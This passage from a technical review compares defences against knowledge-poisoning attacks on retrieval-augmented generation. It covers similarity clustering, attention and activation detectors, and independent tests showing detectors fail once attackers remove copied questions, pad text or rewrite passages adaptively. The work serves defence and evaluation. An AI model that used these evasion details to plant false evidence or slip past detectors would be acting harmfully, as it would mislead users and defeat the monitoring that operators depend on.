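The vocabulary also affected how often the planted documents turned up for harmless questions, which the attacker wanted to avoid. The paper counts an attack as stealthy if the search returns its documents for fewer than 30% of these questions. Six of nine attacks were stealthy on the security site, but none of nine were on Wikipedia. In a follow-up on Wikipedia, none of 25 attacks were stealthy, and harmless questions brought up the planted documents at least 92% of the time. The follow-up sampled only 2,000 articles, though, so the planted documents may have come up partly because the sample had little else on the subject.

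Perplexity also depends on the collection. According to *Semantic Chameleon*, GPT-2 perplexity is typically 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. A threshold of 60 might work on a retailer's product pages but flag much of its IT manual. The attacks in the paper kept perplexity below 100, so they would have passed the threshold of 200 that Kim and colleagues used. An operator whose knowledge base mixes policies, manuals and customer emails probably needs a separate baseline for each.

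### Passages that resemble each other

PoisonedRAG plants five passages for each question, all supporting the same false answer. Even if each passage looks normal, the five may be unusually similar to one another. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports that on MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among harmless ones. A value of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

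Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested 100 questions for each combination of three attacks and three collections. In 896 of these 900 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to each other on average than to the harmless ones. All four exceptions came from the version of PoisonedRAG with swapped-in words on MS MARCO, where the average distance was 0.52 between poisoned passages and 0.63 between poisoned and harmless ones, so the margin was small even when the pattern held.

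GuardRAG, the detector that Jiao and colleagues built on this pattern, retrieves ten passages instead of five and discards near-duplicates. It then measures how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap. In one example, the question is what award a football federation gave the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five poisoned passages name him the world's best defender, when he was in fact voted the best goalkeeper. The sorted distances are:

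0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362 | 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951

GuardRAG sets its threshold in the middle of the gap, at 0.486, and groups passages that lie closer together than that. The five poisoned passages form one group and the other five stay separate. GuardRAG then gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score, which is higher for groups that are larger, more compact and more similar to the question. It removes the group with the highest score, here the poisoned one, and the model then gives the right answer.

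With five poisoned passages per question, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of them and 0% to 10% of the harmless passages, depending on the attack and the collection. GuardRAG again did worst against PoisonedRAG with swapped-in words on MS MARCO.

RAGDefender, the detector from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the retrieved passages into two groups by meaning. It also picks the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If most passages do, it assumes the larger group is poisoned. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. It uses the size of that group as its estimate, N. RAGDefender then finds the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as N passages can form, and removes the N passages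 that feature most strongly in them.

RAGDefender can work even when poisoned passages outnumber harmless ones, because it can assume that the larger group is the poisoned one. With 20 poisoned and five harmless passages per question on Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. It caught 94% of the poisoned passages, or about 19 of the 20, but its average estimate of N, the number of poisoned passages, was 21.4. If the two averages come from the same runs, RAGDefender also removed two or three of the five harmless passages per question on average.

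Kim and colleagues tested several ways of disguising poisoned passages on MS MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as harmless ones. The attack succeeded 8% of the time when they paraphrased the passages with different sentence structures, 12% when they substituted synonyms and 13% when they combined the disguises. When they wrote passages to be as unlike each other as possible, it succeeded 15% of the time, down from 97% without a defence. These rates don't show how many poisoned passages the detector missed.

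Jiao and colleagues gave their attacker more help, letting it write 15 candidate passages for each question and use feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that clustered least while still ranking well. GuardRAG removed 72% of the poisoned passages and cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 23%. In a test that was easier for GuardRAG, the attacker split the five passages into a group of three and a group of two with different content, and GuardRAG still removed 99% of them.

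Grouping can mistake honest agreement for coordinated poison. A good knowledge base should contain pages that agree, such as nine wiki pages that all give the retailer's 30-day limit in slightly different words. Jiao and colleagues tested this problem by adding paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results. GuardRAG removed 36% of the harmless passages, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% with the original results to 72%. In another case, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. GuardRAG grouped five poisoned passages with four correct ones and removed all nine, which left only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

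### Why a single planted passage escapes

A single poisoned passage has no other poisoned passage to resemble. GuardRAG never removes a group smaller than three, so it keeps such a passage unless it groups it with harmless ones. In that case, it may remove the genuine evidence along with the poison.

RAGDefender has no minimum group size, but it can still miss a lone poisoned passage. When the estimate N is 1, it looks only at the most similar pair of passages and removes one of them. If the retriever has returned several pages with the 30-day limit and one with a one-year limit, the most similar pair is probably two of the genuine pages. Kim and colleagues tested one planted passage on HotpotQA, with the open model Vicuna-7B. The attack succeeded against RAGDefender 20% of the time, the same as with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless passages, but they don't give the single passage's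 success rate without the defence.

The gap matters because newer attacks such as CorruptRAG need only one passage per question. A single passage that changes the answer may still be detectable from the model's attention. Choudhary and colleagues found that even one corrupted passage received markedly more attention than harmless ones.

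## Experiments on signals inside the model

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its prompt and recalculates them in every layer. To update a token's activations, a layer mixes in information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much each one contributes. Every layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

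Attention and activations can both reveal a passage that controls the answer. When the retailer's assistant writes "a year", the attention weights indicate which words in the retrieved passages contributed, and the word "year" on the poisoned page probably has a high weight. The activations may also differ between an answer based on genuine text and one based on planted text. Nobody knows in advance which values will change, so a detector has to learn the difference from examples.

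Attention is noisy, however. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that only a few tokens in an influential text carry high weights, so averaging over the whole text hides them. They also found that attention spreads across texts that support the same answer, which makes each one stand out less. Their method therefore averages only the highest weights in each text and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the texts. On HotpotQA, it identified 95% of planted instructions with 95% precision. It starts from an answer already known to be bad, so it helps investigate an attack but does not detect one.

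### Scoring passages by attention

The attention filter built by Choudhary and colleagues works before anyone has noticed a bad answer. It gives each retrieved passage a Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), in three steps:

1. The model answers the question, and the filter averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. The result is a table A, in which A[i, j] is the average attention from token i of the answer to token j of the prompt.
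2. For each passage z, the filter picks the α tokens that receive the most attention, written Top_α(z), and adds up their weights: Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j], where i runs over the answer and j over Top_α(z).
3. It divides each passage's score by the total for all passages and multiplies by 100, so that the results add up to 100%.

Choudhary and colleagues tried counting the top 5 tokens (α = 5), the top 10 (α = 10) and all tokens. Counting only the top few tokens keeps long passages from scoring high just because they have more tokens.

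If no passage dominates, the percentages are similar and their variance is low. While the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and reruns the model on the rest. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes could be poisoned.

Suppose the retailer's assistant retrieves five passages, one of them poisoned, and the operator allows for up to two poisoned ones. The scores are invented:

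| Passage | Score | NPAS | NPAS after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30 days | 0.06 | 15% | 27.5% |
| B: 30 days | 0.05 | 12.5% | 25% |
| C: 30 days | 0.05 | 12.5% | 25% |
| D: 30 days | 0.04 | 10% | 22.5% |
| E: one year | 0.20 | 50% | removed |
| Variance | | 227.5 | 3.1 |

The average NPAS of five passages is always 20%, so the initial variance is (5² + 7.5² + 7.5² + 10² + 30²) ÷ 5 = 227.5. Choudhary and colleagues set their threshold of 26.2 for ten passages, but it will do for this example. The filter removes passage E, which lowers the variance to 3.1, and then stops, although it was allowed to remove one more passage.

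The threshold is the average variance plus one standard deviation, measured by running Llama 2 on clean search results from one dataset. The filter sorts the passages by attention before scoring them, because models attend slightly more to text near the end of the prompt.

One test question asked how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família were complete. The right answer was five, but the poisoned passage gave the number as three. When Llama 2 answered "3", single tokens in that passage, such as "3" and "6", received more attention than many of the harmless passages did in total.

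### How well the attention filter worked

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter on 100 questions from each of four question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and two versions of RealtimeQA (a set of questions about the news), one of which is multiple-choice. They used five models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, a small DeepSeek model and GPT-4o) and five attacks. Four attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, plant false content, and the fifth plants an instruction to give the false answer. The system retrieved ten passages, one of them poisoned.

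The main results cover all five models, three datasets and two of the attacks, which makes 30 combinations. On average, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time without a defence and 7% with the filter set to count all tokens.

The main competing defence was the keyword version of Certified Robust RAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps only the keywords that recur in enough of the answers. The filter's largest advantage in accuracy under attack was about 20 percentage points, with Mistral-7B on the multiple-choice questions (77% correct, compared with 57% for the keyword defence). With Llama 3.1 on the same questions, the filter did up to 22 points worse. Llama 3.1 had trouble with these questions when it read all the passages together, and got only 44% right even without an attack. The keyword defence also let fewer attacks through in 23 of the 30 combinations,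 so the filter's advantage is in accuracy, and only with some models.

In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in only 47% for one combination. With no attack, it removed a passage for 24% of questions on average, ranging from 9% to 36% by model and dataset. Because it could remove at most one passage in ten, it lost only about 2% of harmless passages. Accuracy on clean results fell by 4 to 6 points on average. False positives this frequent may be tolerable in a silent filter, but not in an alarm that staff have to investigate.

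The best value of α depended on the attack. With Llama 2 on HotpotQA, planted instructions succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 44% when the filter counted all tokens and 11% when it counted only the top five. The planted instructions were short, so long harmless passages may have outscored them when all tokens were counted. The filter worked least well against CorruptRAG. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, that attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 15% to 39% of the time with the filter.

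Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own filter using a program with full access to the model and the other passages. The program repeatedly rewrote each poisoned passage and tried to lower the variance while keeping the false answer. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. Each figure is based on only 20 questions, mostly ones on which an ordinary attack had already worked, and a single question could take five hours of computing. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports a more successful attack. It got past the filter 90% of the time on Natural Questions and produced the false answer 72% of the time, while earlier attacks reached at most 52% and 17%.

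Successes like these are possible because attention is only a proxy for a passage's causal effect on the answer. Removing each passage and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test, but it requires running the model many times. According to Wang and colleagues, one leading method of this kind takes more than 100 seconds per question, compared with about ten for theirs. Measuring attention is faster, but it works best against attackers who don't know it is being measured.

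### Attention that collapses onto a few documents

In August 2026, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, described the same concentration of attention under the name "attention collapse". Their detector, D-SCAN, divides the attention each document receives by the document's length, converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

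Entropy is highest when every document gets an equal share, which for five documents gives 1.61 using natural logarithms. With the shares in the laptop example (50%, 15%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 10%), it falls to 1.38. D-SCAN combines this entropy with similar measures for individual tokens, using a linear classifier, a formula that gives each measure a fixed weight. Setting those weights requires labelled examples of clean and poisoned results, whereas the attention filter needs only clean ones.

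Ren and colleagues trained and tested D-SCAN with Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA and two other sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. In the poisoned examples, two of the five documents came from PoisonedRAG. D-SCAN's AUROC was 0.83–0.93 when the model answered each question ten times and 0.80–0.88 when it answered once. The paper does not report a false-positive rate, so an operator can't tell from these results how many false alarms to expect.

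There are two reasons for caution. Ren and colleagues had a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge the documents without access to attention weights, and it scored 0.79 to 0.85 on the same test. The poisoned documents were also longer than the clean ones, and Kumar and Sahaym found that counting words would have given an AUROC of 0.999.

D-SCAN's performance is unknown against attacks other than PoisonedRAG, and on questions that one page can answer, such as the one about laptop returns. A model answering such a question may well concentrate on a single genuine page, which would also lower the entropy.

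In the experiments, poisoned answers also had higher average token probabilities than clean ones, even though the model's sources conflicted. A monitor that looks for uncertainty would therefore tend to miss these attacks. D-SCAN also detected many attacks that failed to change the answer, which could warn an operator that someone is attempting an attack.

### Detectors trained on activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations of the last token in the prompt, collected from every layer just before the model answers. These activations summarise the question and everything the model has retrieved. RevPRAG classifies the answer as a whole and does not identify which passage is responsible for a poisoned one.

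Its training data consists of activations from two kinds of answers: correct ones based on clean passages, and false ones that an attack produced. A neural network learns to convert the activations into a shorter list of numbers so that answers of the same kind end up close together. In each training step it compares an answer a with another of the same kind, p, and one of the opposite kind, n, using the loss

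L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m, 0)

where D is distance and m is a required margin. If p is at distance 2, n is at distance 2.5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The loss reaches zero once n is farther away than p by at least the margin. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of about 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across five open models and the three collections from the PoisonedRAG experiment, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. Detectors that look for similar passages fail when only one of five retrieved passages is poisoned, but RevPRAG still caught 97% to 99% of poisoned answers in that case and flagged 2% to 5% of correct ones.

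These results come from data much like the training data. The main experiments tested PoisonedRAG and two other attacks that alter text to mislead the system, but not planted instructions or attacks designed to evade RevPRAG. Neither kind of training answer includes ordinary mistakes, in which the model misreads a clean passage, and it is unclear whether RevPRAG would flag those. When Ren and colleagues tested RevPRAG on their own data, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. RevPRAG is trained on successful attacks, and their test included attacks that had failed to change the answer, which may explain part of the drop.

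*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from a different model, the reranker. Many RAG systems use this small model to put search results in a better order. It reads the question together with each passage and summarises the pair as a list of numbers. The paper's detector, CEG-RAG, uses that list, so it can act before any passage reaches the main model.

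CEG-RAG's training labels indicate only whether a set of search results contains poison, and the detector identifies the poisoned passages by comparing many sets. It still needs many examples. According to CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, the project's public description, the researchers sampled 4,000 questions from each of the three usual collections and planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 2,000 of them.

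CEG-RAG detected 98% of poisoned result sets on MS MARCO, 95% on Natural Questions and 85% on HotpotQA. The paper's abstract describes the false-positive rates as "very low" without giving figures. When CEG-RAG detects poison, it replaces the suspicious passages with lower-ranked search results. After this replacement, the attack succeeded 6% to 16% of the time. Removing the false answer did not always restore the correct one. The model answered correctly in 50% of cases on MS MARCO but only 14% on HotpotQA.

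All of these tests used PoisonedRAG, and the reranker may be responding to the copy of the target question in PoisonedRAG's passages. It is unclear whether CEG-RAG would catch a poisoned passage written differently.

### Influential words that recur

TRACE, the detector in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, needs no training data. It looks for words that have a strong influence on the model in several passages at once. For each token, it calculates

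Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means that a small change to the token would noticeably change how likely the model is to begin its reply with that phrase.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in enough passages. In a second round, it replaces y with each of these phrases in turn, checks again for influential words that recur, and raises an alarm if it finds any. With five false pages on laptop returns, the recurring word might be "year", and the operator could also learn from it what the attacker wanted the assistant to say. In the tests, TRACE identified at least part of the false answer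 about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and over 70% on HotpotQA.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with six open models on PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned passages per question and five passages retrieved. Its best detection rates, above 90% in nearly every test, came from a lenient setting that flags results more readily, while its best false-positive rates, about 8% on average, came from a strict one, so an operator can't get both at once. With a setting in between, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean results, averaged over three models.

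Many of TRACE's false alarms come from clean passages that agree with each other, as with detectors that group similar passages. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean result sets in which at least three passages supported the right answer, and TRACE flagged 39% of these sets at its intermediate setting.

Chen and colleagues exclude attacks with a single poisoned passage from TRACE's scope because they leave it no recurring words to find. The attention filter, by contrast, depends on one or a few passages standing out. When Choudhary and colleagues poisoned four of the ten retrieved passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded 33% of the time despite the filter. An operator could run both methods but would get false alarms from both. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen, since false alarms will outnumber real ones where attacks are rare.

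### When the answering model is closed

Tan and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could run one of these detectors itself. Its customers normally can't read the model's internals, so they have to monitor an open model as a stand-in.

Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the stand-in for GPT-4o. The table compares the results with those for Mistral-7B monitored directly. The figures are averages over three datasets and two attacks, with the filter counting all tokens:

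| | Mistral-7B, own attention | GPT-4o, Mistral-7B's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 24% | 24% |
| Attack success, filter | 6% | 7% |
| Correct answers under attack, filter | 62% | 58% |
| Correct answers under attack, keyword defence | 53% | 62% |

The substitution barely affected the attack success rate. Without an attack, the filter reduced accuracy by about six points in both cases. But with GPT-4o the filter lost its advantage over the keyword defence, which did better on both measures and needs no access to any model's internals. The experiment can't show how much of this is due to the substitution, because nobody outside OpenAI can run the filter on GPT-4o's own attention weights.

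A stand-in could also react differently from the model it represents. If a poisoned passage changes the main model's behavior but not the stand-in's, the stand-in's attention may look normal. That risk probably grows with the difference between the two models, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

CEG-RAG mostly avoids the problem because the retailer can run an open reranker in front of any answering model. The detector classifies passages using the activations of the same reranker that orders the search results, so it needs no stand-in. However, it has no information about how the passages will affect the answering model.

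## Independent tests of the poisoned-document detectors

A detector's designers usually choose the poisoned texts used to test it, and that choice can largely determine the result. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents and ran several of the detectors themselves. In many of the evaluations, the poisoned texts had an obvious feature that an attacker could have left out, and some detectors did much worse on texts without it.

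### Cues in the test data

The most common cue available to detectors is the target question, which PoisonedRAG copies into every passage. Kumar and Sahaym verified that 8 of the 21 evaluations used poison containing the question. In five others, the poisoned texts instead repeated a fragment two to ten times or differed in length from the clean ones. Two used other kinds of poison without the question, and the published material for the remaining six doesn't show whether the poison contained it. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the operating point, so readers can't tell how much harmless text the detectors removed along with the poison.

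The survey covers several detectors from the laboratory experiments:

| Detector | Target question in the test poison? | Other cue | False-positive rate at the operating point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | Yes | None listed | In part |
| RAGuard | Unclear | None listed | Yes |
| RevPRAG | Unclear | None listed | Yes |
| GMTP | No | Swapped-in words | Yes |
| Attention filter | Only in planted instructions | False text appears twice | Yes |
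| D-SCAN | No | Poison longer than clean text | No |

To measure how much the copied question matters, Kumar and Sahaym took the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for Natural Questions and deleted the question from each one, leaving the rest unchanged. The search still returned 93% of them. They then ran their own versions of several detectors on both sets. One was TrustRAG, which groups similar passages in its first stage and removes suspicious groups. (In its second stage, which this test left out, the answering model compares the remaining passages with what it already knows.)

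| Detector | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without | Harmless flagged, with question | Harmless flagged, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity alone | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Check for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, probably in large part because it scores how closely a passage matches the question. The last row shows the results of a program that does little more than check whether a passage contains the question. On the original passages, this program made fewer errors of both kinds than RAGuard, so RAGuard's success on those passages is not evidence that it can detect anything subtler than a copied question.

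Cheng and colleagues reported that RAGuard missed 3% to 8% of PoisonedRAG's passages, well below the 19% in this test. The re-implementation, the smaller collection or the different retriever may explain the difference.

Length also distinguished poisoned from clean texts in a collection of medical abstracts. The poisoned texts had a median of 42 words, and all fell outside the range that covers the middle 90% of clean-text lengths. Counting words alone caught every one without a false alarm. Perplexity caught 94% of these poisoned texts, which Kumar and Sahaym had generated themselves from a template, but none of PoisonedRAG's own passages on Natural Questions.

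### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose a detector gives each document a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. In its designers' tests, harmless documents score below 0.05 and poisoned ones above 0.95. An attacker then writes poisoned documents that score 0.2. They still score higher than every harmless document, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but the detector flags none of them.

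The detector that Kumar and Sahaym built themselves failed in nearly this way on the padded medical texts. It was a small neural network that judged documents by features such as their length and their overlap with the question. The table compares that result with those for the original poison and other altered versions:

| Medical poison | AUROC | Missed at the chosen threshold | Missed when flagging 5% of harmless texts |
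|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Padded to normal length with shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32% |
| Padded to normal length with ordinary prose | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57% |
| Normal length, question removed | About 0.5 | 100% | About 96% |

The network had learned to associate short texts with poisoning, so a normal length lowered a poisoned text's score below the threshold. Other features, such as the copied question, preserved most of the ranking. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the network without the length feature, it missed only 2.6% of the texts padded with shuffled words, and its AUROC rose to 0.999.

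An operator could partly fix this kind of failure by choosing the threshold from the scores of clean documents. A threshold that flags 5% of clean documents would have caught about two-thirds of the texts padded with shuffled words, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless documents. No threshold helps in the last row of the table, where the detector ranks documents no better than chance.

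The near-total failure was partly due to the network itself. A set of decision trees using the same features caught all of the padded texts, though it also failed once both cues were gone. Padding also weakened TrustRAG, a published filter, whose first stage caught all of the original medical poison but missed 83% of the version padded with shuffled words.

Kumar and Sahaym withdrew a similar finding that the perplexity detector and RAGuard relied on length. Both detectors had missed many poisoned texts padded with ordinary prose, but none padded with shuffled words. The fluent prose had lowered the texts' perplexity, so the misses did not show that the detectors relied on length. The misses still matter to operators, because attackers can also pad poisoned texts with fluent prose.

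### Filters that look for similar passages

Some detectors work without the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the published code of TrustRAG's first stage and of RAGDefender, giving each filter five poisoned and five clean passages per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the question included and 98% without it, along with 12% of the clean passages in both cases. RAGDefender removed 88% of the poisoned passages and 5% of the clean ones with the question included, and 83% and 7% without it. Both filters look for passages that resemble each other, and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question still resemble each other without the question.

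The filters performed worse when they received only the top five search results, as in their designers' set-up. Without the copied question, the search returned an average of 2.4 poisoned passages instead of 4.8. TrustRAG then removed 85% of the poisoned passages it received. RAGDefender removed 60%, leaving about one per question.

With the copied question, TrustRAG removed 99% of the poisoned passages, but the test gave it little opportunity to tell good text from bad. All five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84 questions.

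Kumar and Sahaym's study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, a single retriever, and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, compared with millions in the original PoisonedRAG experiment. Except when testing published code, they used their own versions of other teams' detectors, which caused at least one error. In an earlier draft, an embedding-based detector called DRS appeared to flag 94.5% of harmless medical texts because the researchers had calibrated it on too few documents. The corrected figure is 3.5%. They also proposed predicting how easy a test will be from how often the poisoned text contains the question and how much its lengths overlap with those of clean text. This worked when they compared whole collections, but they had only four. For individual combinations of collection, attack and detector, the prediction was in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.

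A benchmark on full-size collections also found large differences between filters. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks against seven defences. Several of the researchers had also worked on CorruptRAG. Their benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB), gave these attack success rates on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering:

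| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Embedding-length filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG | 89% | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| Planted instructions | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% |

TrustRAG held the success rate of all 13 attacks to 6% or less. The embedding-length filter was nearly useless, although it had been very effective with the same retriever in the GMTP experiments. The performance of such simple filters evidently depends on details of the set-up.

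RSB used both of TrustRAG's stages, so some of the protection behind its low rates came from the model's own knowledge. That knowledge may include who recorded a famous song, but it can't include a retailer's returns policy. The benchmark also planted five texts per question even for CorruptRAG, which needs only one, so it did not test TrustRAG against a single planted text. For one attack whose planted texts the search never returned, TrustRAG reduced the share of correct answers from 99% to 82%.

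Zhang and colleagues also made the collections harder to attack by adding correct texts for each question. In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct text per question, as it might in a wiki with a single page on laptop returns. Adding five texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% with five added texts and to 20% with 30. The added texts began with the target question, which helped them rank highly, so ordinary pages would probably protect less.

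A filter's results also vary with the system around it. Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender in BlendedRAG, a system that combines several search methods. The PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell from 94% to 45% on HotpotQA, but only from 87% to 78% on MS MARCO.

Detectors that look for a single outlier can miss attacks that plant several similar passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested two detectors that examine only the search scores of the retrieved passages, one measuring the gap between scores and the other their spread. Their thresholds were meant to flag 1% of clean results. On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage planted per question, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted per question, neither stopped any of the 96 such answers. One poisoned passage probably scores well above the rest, while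 five similar ones score about the same and leave no gap. On Natural Questions, even with one planted passage per question, the detectors stopped only 32 and 36 of 64 such answers.

### A layered defence that depended on one cue

Combining several checks might seem to solve the problem, since an attacker would have to get past all of them. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built such a defence and then published its failure. Their system has three layers:

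1. Before a document enters the knowledge base, the system scores its text for signs of poisoning and rejects it if the score reaches 0.5.
2. The system ranks the retrieved documents by trust, based on their source, their agreement with one another and their relevance to the question.
3. Three models from different companies answer the question. If they disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted document and tries again.

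The researchers used PoisonedRAG's released passages on the full collections. They then removed the copied question, gave each document an ordinary title, and repeated the attack. They changed nothing else and did not tune the poison against the defence.

| Collection and attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, changed format | 56% | 62% |
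| HotpotQA, original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, changed format | 86% | 85% |

The copied question had given every original passage on Natural Questions a score of exactly 0.5, just enough for rejection. Without the copied question, the first layer missed all 500 passages on each of three collections. Removing it also lowered undefended attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%, but that was still far better for the attacker than 1%.

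The second layer then often ranked poisoned passages above clean ones, because passages written to support the same false answer shared many words. When the models disagreed, the third layer removed the least trusted document, which could be the only correct one.

Agreement among the models was a poor sign of a correct answer. Average agreement, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, was 0.94 when none of the five passages was poisoned and 0.84 when four were. When all five were poisoned, agreement rose to 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The models came from different companies, but they had all read the same false evidence. With only one poisoned passage, the attack still succeeded 13% of the time.

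Mohanty and colleagues had assumed that the second layer would work as long as fewer than half of the passages were poisoned. They found that it began to favor poisoned passages once 21% of the passages were poisoned on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. They could not find a formula that predicted these limits.

The defence's first layer should also have measured how far each document's embedding lies from the centre of the collection, but the experiment's program never calculated that centre, so the check did nothing. A working check might have caught some of the passages. The defence made matters worse only on Natural Questions; on HotpotQA it gave no protection.

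### What an attack success rate leaves out

A defence can cause false answers as well as prevent them. Dahal and Xiong therefore recorded four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned search results, each with and without the defence. Let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer from the reply, and J the share on which the attacker's answer appears only with the defence. The net reduction in attack success is

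N = P − J

Comparing an attack's overall success rate with and without a defence gives only the net change, not how many replies lost the attacker's answer and how many gained it. With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies out of 100 and introduced it into 20 others, so the attack's success rate stayed at 60%.

Most of the new failures were scoring errors. The program had counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a failure, even if the reply mentioned it only to question or reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 replies that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 new failures.

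A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, which changed which defence looked best. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, the simple text match counted the attack as successful in 46% of cases against TrustRAG and 42% against an adapted version of the keyword defence. The judge found endorsement in 7% of TrustRAG's replies and 20% of the keyword defence's. Merely telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsement from 42% to 55%.

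The judge often returned "uncertain". It matched human reviewers on 64 of 95 replies, and on 64 of the 69 where it gave a definite verdict. It left about 70% of TrustRAG's replies to clean questions undecided, so it remains unclear how many correct answers are lost by using that defence. Dahal and Xiong also tested adapted versions of the defences rather than exact copies.

Scoring rules can also miss successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an attack that planted false amendments to UK building rules. All 18 test answers gave the false value and presented it as the replacement for the true one. The scoring rule counted none of them as successful attacks because they also mentioned the true value, even though a builder following them would have used the false one.

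He's main experiment shows how a defence can reach a success rate of zero without detecting anything. LightRAG, the system He attacked, retrieves text chunks along with descriptions of people, objects and relationships that it extracts from the documents. One layer of the defence keeps text chunks only if their files are on an official list. Another checks whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer, and withholds the answer if not. (A third, which compares values in the relationships with official ones, had no measurable effect.)

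| Active layers | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source list | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Source list and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The combination in the last row had the lowest attack success, but it answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than the undefended system did. In this test, the answer check never found a contradiction between an answer and its evidence. It withheld answers it could not confirm, including most of the correct answers to clean questions. The source list worked much better, but it excluded the poisoned documents because they were unlisted, without examining their content.

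### When an adaptive attack does no better

Researchers increasingly test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often they still do not. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, found little cause for concern about adaptive testing in 51% of the studies it classed under poisoning, prompt injection and source tracing. In 45%, the researchers documented an adaptive attack as one of the ways their system could fail.

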